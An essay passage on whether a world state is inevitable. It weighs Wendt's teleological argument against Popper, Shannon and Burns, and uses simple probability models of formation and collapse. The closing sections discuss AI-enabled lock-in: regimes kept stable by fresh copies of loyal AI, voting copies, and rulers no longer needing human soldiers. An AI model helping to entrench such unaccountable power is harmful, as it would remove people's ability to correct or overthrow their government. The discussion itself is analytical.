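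A world government that depended on one AI system would give attackers a single target. Suppose they have a 1 per cent chance each year of disabling any given government's system. A single worldwide system would then have a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in a century. With twenty governments running different systems, at least one system would fail in about 18 per cent of years, but all twenty would almost never fail in the same year. Separate governments lose this protection if they use the same software, since one flaw could then disable all their systems.

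### Regions that need no larger state

AI could also reduce the benefits of belonging to a large country. In the earlier example of Alesina and colleagues' model, the best number of countries under free trade was ten. If AI cut the fixed cost of government to a quarter, the best number would double to twenty, because small countries could then afford their own courts and ministries. If it instead cut the cost of disagreement to a quarter, the best number would fall to five. If it cut both to a quarter, the best number would stay at ten.

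AI could reduce the disadvantages of being a small country or those of being a large one. A small country could use AI to do the work of thousands of specialist officials it cannot afford. A large one could use AI to offer each region its own school curriculum in its own language, which would give people less reason to leave. So on this model, the claim that AI makes government cheaper is not an argument for larger states.

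Access to a large market would matter less if robots could make most goods locally. A region could then secede without losing much income, even if its neighbours closed their borders. But it would still need chips, minerals and energy, and hardly any region could produce all three. As long as advanced chips come from a few factories, whoever controls those factories has leverage over every region that depends on AI.

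### Evidence that would show which effects are stronger

The effects of AI on the size of states should become visible well before a world state forms or becomes impossible.

| What to observe | Sign of movement towards one authority | Sign of lasting division |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties | Inspectors can punish violations, and no government can expel them | Governments verify treaties but keep enforcement to themselves |
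| Armies | Machines from one supplier replace most soldiers | Armies use several suppliers and keep people who can refuse orders |
| Government AI | Most governments use one system and cannot replace it | Governments use several systems and change them freely |
| Computer security | Defending a large network becomes cheaper than attacking it | Small groups can repeatedly disable central systems |
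| Secession | Governments hold unwilling regions at little cost | Regions leave and prosper |

The effective number that Taagepera used for polities could also measure how far governments depend on one AI system. If three systems served governments with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the world's people, the effective number of systems would be 1 ÷ (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6. A fall towards one would be a warning sign of a singleton but not proof, because copies of the same system might still serve rival governments.

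Any effect on territory will take longer to appear. Since 1800, six to ten states at a time have each held more than 2 per cent of the world's land, and three or four have joined or left this group every half-century. *Engineer Empires* calls the period since 2000 unusually quiet. If AI extends the reach of governments, more states should join the group than leave it.

Attempts at secession would be the most informative evidence, because they test information, administration and loyalty together. A government that could foresee a revolt, run the province without local officials and garrison it with machines would have overcome the difficulties Britain faced in India. If provinces kept breaking away from governments with these advantages, it would be hard to argue that AI had made a world state much more likely.

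## When a tendency would amount to inevitability

A tendency can be real and very old without being inevitable. The philosopher Karl Popper explained why in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which attacks the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course. Unlike a law such as gravity, which holds at all times and places, a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* calls laws immutable and trends contingent. Population growth, for instance, may continue for centuries and then stop within a decade.

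Listing the conditions behind a trend and checking that they will continue is an unreliable way to forecast, as Jordan (1963) explains in *Philosophy and Ideology*. Even someone who knows some of the conditions can never be sure of having found them all, and the further ahead the forecast reaches, the more likely one of them is to change. The number of polities fell while conquest paid and rulers could keep what they took. Both conditions weakened after 1945, which nobody could have learned from a count of polities made in 1900.

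Popper also argued that new knowledge shapes history and that nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as saying that this argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that history depends on the growth of knowledge. He accepted forecasts of what will happen under certain conditions. His argument therefore counts heavily against anyone who predicts when a singleton will arise by assuming a future breakthrough. It counts less against Wendt, who needs to know only that rival states will keep making war more destructive, not which weapons they will invent. But even that prediction is partly a guess about discoveries, since a cheap and reliable defence would make war less destructive.

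### An end-state without a plan

Wendt agrees that extrapolation cannot make anything inevitable, so he turns to teleology. Aristotle distinguished four kinds of cause. For example, a house exists because of the builders' labour, the bricks, the blueprint and the purpose of the people who wanted it. Most modern scientists count only causes like the builders' labour. Wendt wants to bring back explanations that appeal to the end a process leads to, without claiming that the world has a purpose. He compares the world to a puppy, which grows into a dog without trying to become one.

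His mechanism combines local interactions with constraints on the whole system. He illustrates the interactions with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A few white families leave a neighbourhood when the first black family arrives, a few more leave after the second, and eventually all have gone, although almost none of them objected to a mixed neighbourhood at the start. For the constraints, he cites Waltz's argument that anarchy eliminates states that fail to balance against threats, whatever those states intend.

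Together these can give a system an attractor, a condition it tends towards and then stays in. A marble rolled into a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it started. Gravity and the shape of the bowl move it there, not its future resting place. Wendt responds similarly to the objection that teleology makes the future cause the present. In his theory, present constraints drive the change, because each arrangement short of a world state produces conflicts it cannot contain, and states respond with tighter rules until no further rules are needed.

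This makes teleology respectable, but it doesn't show that the world has the attractor Wendt describes. He acknowledges that some systems settle into a repeating cycle instead of a single condition, as populations of foxes and rabbits can. Popper pointed out that someone who had watched only one caterpillar could not predict that it would become a butterfly. We have the same problem with world history, because we have only one world to observe.

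The evidence Wendt accepts (the record of consolidation, the histories of existing states, and computer simulations) would look much the same if empires grew and broke up in a cycle. The number of polities would still fall while empires were growing. Existing states formed beside other states, so their histories provide little evidence about a state with no neighbours. Simulation results depend on the rules, and when simulated provinces could secede, polities repeatedly grew and broke up.

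In the lecture *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) also points to the integration of the European Union and to great powers increasingly asking the UN to authorise their use of force, as in the Gulf War, Bosnia and Libya, though not in Kosovo or in Iraq in 2003. But Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the United States bombed Iran in 2025 without UN authorisation. A practice that a few governments can abandon within a decade is a trend in Popper's sense.

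Wendt argues that anyone who denies that a world state will form must believe consolidation will stop, perhaps with two states balancing each other forever, which he finds implausible. But consolidation could stop at any number of states, and people can doubt his forecast without predicting that number.

### Whether people could choose otherwise

Wendt helped found constructivism, a school of thought which holds that states' interests depend on how they see themselves and each other. He had written that anarchy is what states make of it. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) objected that if this is true, states can also maintain anarchy. Shannon calls a world state possible "but by no means inevitable" and accuses Wendt of relying on people's struggles while neglecting their power to choose.

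Wendt said in 2003 that people choose the route to a world state and are responsible for how much suffering it involves. In his later exchange with Shannon, he replied that teleological thinking makes people aware of how their everyday actions help or hinder the end-state. He added that it gives them hope and the belief that collectives, like individuals, can decide their own fate. These are benefits of believing the theory, not evidence for it. The belief that collectives can decide their fate is also hard to reconcile with inevitability, since such a collective could decide to stay divided.

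Free choice alone does not refute Wendt. Office workers may leave whenever they like, but the building will still be empty by midnight because each of them wants to go home at some point. Shannon's objection succeeds only if people could keep making choices that leave the world divided. Governments have made such choices throughout history, so Wendt has to show that they will eventually find a divided world unbearable.

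Tatum (2012), in *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, objects that random events can put institutions on a new path, which scholars can explain only afterwards. This is too strong, because institutions can return to their old path after a small shock. A large enough shock can dislodge them, though, and they may then settle into a different stable arrangement. Tatum's example suggests how a divided world could last. People still type on the QWERTY keyboard, although better layouts exist, because everybody has already learned it. Separate states might survive in the same way, since each government has built its army, laws and taxes around sovereignty and would find it very hard to change.

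Belief in the forecast can also affect whether it comes true, which Popper called the Oedipus effect. Wendt thinks people who expect a world state may adjust their interests and bring it closer. He admits that they might also use the belief to justify war against those who resist, and he cites Nazism and Bolshevism as movements that committed atrocities in the name of historical destiny. People who dislike the prospect of a world state may organise against it, which would delay it.

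### The moral argument of 2015

Wendt's 2003 argument did not depend on a world state being good. In the lecture he still calls one inevitable, but says the moral case is now "essential to the explanatory story". He believes trade and nuclear weapons have made war between major states almost impossible, and he expects liberal democracy to spread until states no longer want to attack each other. Such a world would already be peaceful, so fear of war would not give states a reason to form a world state.

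Wendt expects the inconsistency of liberal democrats to bring about the last step towards a world state. Liberals hold that everyone has the same basic rights, yet rich countries keep out people who happened to be born elsewhere. Supporters of democracy hold that people should have a say in any power that affects them, yet Iraqis had no say in the American decision to invade their country. A people cannot settle democratically who belongs to it, because somebody must first decide who may vote. Wendt thinks democratic citizens will not accept these contradictions for ever. He concedes that nobody could force the United States to join a world state, but he expects Americans to choose to join.

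The forecast now requires liberal democracy to spread everywhere and survive. Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties worldwide, reported a decline every year from 2006 to 2024. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) explores an unlikely but serious outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

People must also resolve the contradictions the way Wendt expects. The United States declared in 1776 that all men are created equal but did not abolish slavery until 1865, after a civil war. So moral contradictions can have large effects, but they can also last for generations. People can also end a contradiction by giving up the principle instead of the practice, for example by deciding that only fellow citizens have a claim to equal treatment.

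The political scientist Timothy Burns, who spoke against Wendt at the same event, denies in *What's Wrong With a World State* (2015) that the evidence shows a world state is inevitable, but mainly argues that it would be bad. In his view, people learn courage, generosity and self-government within particular nations and traditions, and a government of all humanity would have to weaken these. With no enemies left, no people could again have what Churchill in 1940 called its finest hour. Burns also thinks Wendt relies too much on technology, because better communication does not turn strangers into a community.

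Many people would gladly give up such hours to end war. But the forecast depends less on whether Burns is right than on how many people agree with him. If a world state can't form until people want it on moral grounds, those who share his values can delay it for as long as there are enough of them. Burns ended by asking the students in his audience to delay it.

### How a small chance could become a certainty

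In our own model, we assume only that a world state has a fixed chance *p* of forming each year, for whatever reason. The chance that none has formed after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*, which shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, a world state has an even chance of forming within 693 years and a 95 per cent chance within about 3,000. If a world state is permanent once formed, and no other outcome is permanent, the world will eventually be under one with probability 1.

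Now suppose some other permanent outcome, such as extinction, has a chance *q* each year. Let *P* be the probability that the world state comes first. Either it forms this year, or neither outcome occurs and the same situation returns next year, so

*P* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*P*

which gives *P* = *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*). If both chances are 0.1 per cent, *P* is one half. Waiting longer does not help, because the rival outcome becomes more likely with time too.

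Suppose a world state has a chance *p* of forming in each year without one, and a chance *r* of dissolving in each year it exists. In the long run, world states form as often as they dissolve. If *x* is the share of time the world spends under one, then *xr* = (1 − *x*)*p*, so *x* = *p* ÷ (*p* + *r*). A world state is then certain to form eventually, but also certain to end.

Finally, *p* may shrink. Suppose the chance is 10 per cent in the first century and halves in every century after that. The chance that a world state never forms is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which settles at about 81 per cent. If the chance shrinks more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter of its first value and so on, a world state forms eventually, but it would take more than 50,000 years for the chance that one has formed to reach 50 per cent.

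| Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1%, world state permanent, no rival | Certain eventually |
| *p* = 0.1%, *q* = 0.01% | 91% chance that the world state comes first |
| *p* = 0.1%, *q* = 0.1% | 50% chance |
| *p* = 0.1%, *q* = 1% | 9% chance |
| *p* = 0.1%, *r* = 0.5% | World state exists 17% of the time |
| 10% in the first century, halving each century | 19% chance that one ever forms |

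A constant *p* is the assumption most favourable to inevitability, but *p* could fall over time. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI as hardware spreads, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models, and that nobody may notice the point of no return. Barnett is writing about restraining AI rather than world government, but if governments would unite mainly to control AI, they would lose their main reason to unite once control became impossible, and *p* would fall.

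By Wilkinson's averages, past civilisations alternated between 380 years of division and 200 years of unity. If world states formed and dissolved on that pattern, the world would be united about a third of the time. Wendt says that a world state need not last for ever, because outside shocks could break it up. He denies only that something inside it must do so. Unity for a third of the time would not satisfy him, because the world would then be in a cycle.

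### Outcomes that would rule out a world state

Extinction is the clearest alternative to a world state, because nobody could recover from it. Taagepera's even odds of a world state by about 3800 correspond to a constant chance of roughly 0.04 per cent a year. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, or about 0.18 per cent a year. If both rates held indefinitely, a world state would come first less than one time in five. Neither rate is likely to stay constant, and Ord's catastrophes include some permanent tyrannies that might be world governments. Still, the longer a world state is expected to take, the lower the yearly risk of catastrophe has to be for one to form first.

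A permanent order of several powers would also prevent a world state. P2P Foundation's *Panarchy Is What We Make Of It*, a reply to Wendt, agrees that the world is heading towards a stable condition, but proposes that this will be what it calls panarchy rather than a world state. In the model, however, an order that lasts a long time may only delay a world state. If it has even a tiny constant chance each year of giving way to one, it eventually will. For the order to be permanent, that chance must fall towards zero, perhaps because defence becomes so much easier than attack that nobody can conquer anyone, and because the powers no longer have problems that only a common government could solve.

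Dispersal into space could prevent a singleton without preventing a world state. A message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so one government could rule both planets at least as easily as London ruled India before the telegraph. But the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, so a government on Earth would wait over eight years for a reply from a colony there. People on Earth could still form a world state after colonists had left for other stars, but a singleton over all intelligent life from Earth would probably have to form before they left, or build obedience into them.

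### Whether the world would recover from every setback

Wendt expects the world to take two steps forward for every step back. Taken literally, this means that each step has a two-thirds chance of going forward. Suppose each step moves the world by one of his five stages, and it starts at the second, the society of states. If the world can never fall below the first stage, it is certain to reach the fifth, a world state, eventually. But if a step back from the first stage means a catastrophe from which nobody recovers, the chance of reaching a world state is only (1 − (½)²) ÷ (1 − (½)⁵), or about 77 per cent, even though every step is twice as likely to go forward as back.

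Wendt's test case is an Axis victory in the Second World War. He argues that the resulting empire, like any other, would have had to recognise its subjects or break up, and that history would have moved forward again either way. He does not consider the possibility that an empire could last without recognising its subjects.

AI could make such an empire possible by ending rulers' need for human workers and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that states might then treat people as threats or inconveniences to manage. A permanent empire would confirm Bostrom's forecast of a singleton, because nobody could overthrow it. But it would refute Wendt's forecast, because its rule would not be legitimate and the struggle for recognition would have failed.

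### Whether a world state could be permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, examine why governments have fallen. Foreign states invaded them or caused unrest by their example. Leaders aged and died, and their successors changed course. New technology helped spread new values, as the printing press did with Protestantism. Soldiers and citizens rebelled. A world state would have no foreign enemies, and Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI able to do all human work could remove the other causes.

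Writing for Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan called succession the key to whether a totalitarian state lasts. After Mao died in 1976, for example, his successors soon began to dismantle the collective farms. Caplan thinks rivalry makes succession harder to control, because a regime that wants to keep up with richer countries has to expose its future leaders to them. A world government would remove this problem. But Caplan may overrate succession. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would rule for only four more years.

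An AI system does not have to age. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a regime that saves a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workers with fresh copies. Finnveden and colleagues add that a government could store the copies in many places and let them vote. If each copy independently makes a wrong decision 1 per cent of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 per cent. But copies of one model may share a flaw, and then they would all make the same wrong decision.

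A government that lasts for millions of years would also meet situations its founders never imagined. Its AI systems would have to learn about these situations, and doing so might change the systems' values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest asking a fresh copy of the AI to judge each hard case or, in the extreme, banning philosophy and new technology. They are less sure that AI can be kept faithful than that information can be stored, but they think it more likely than not that a government could eliminate internal drift. They claim only that such permanence is feasible, not that anyone will choose it.

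A world state could last for ever without being perfectly stable at the start. By the same arithmetic, if it had a 10 per cent chance of collapse in its first century and halved the risk in each later one, it would have an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the risk stayed constant, however small, it would eventually collapse.

Even a world state with the power to survive might not be permanent, because it might dissolve itself, as Czechoslovakia did at the end of 1992. Riedel's definition in *What is lock-in?* therefore requires a singleton to have stable values before those values count as locked in. A democratic world state that let each generation change its mind would be less permanent than a tyranny, and many people would consider that an advantage.

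In Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He feared that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes might help to create a totalitarian one. *Stable totalitarianism* considers the danger less pressing than some others because a regime would have to complete several unlikely steps, first dominating much of the world and then entrenching itself. These estimates are guesses, and Caplan's predates today's AI, but an unlikely outcome matters more if nobody can undo it.

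None of this makes a world state more likely to form. The same methods could help separate states last, since each could use loyal AI systems to prevent coups, guard its borders and hold its leaders to old treaties. Finnveden and colleagues say that civilisation could stabilise in many forms, and that the form may depend on early events. If they are right, AI could make some political order permanent, but a world state is only one possibility.
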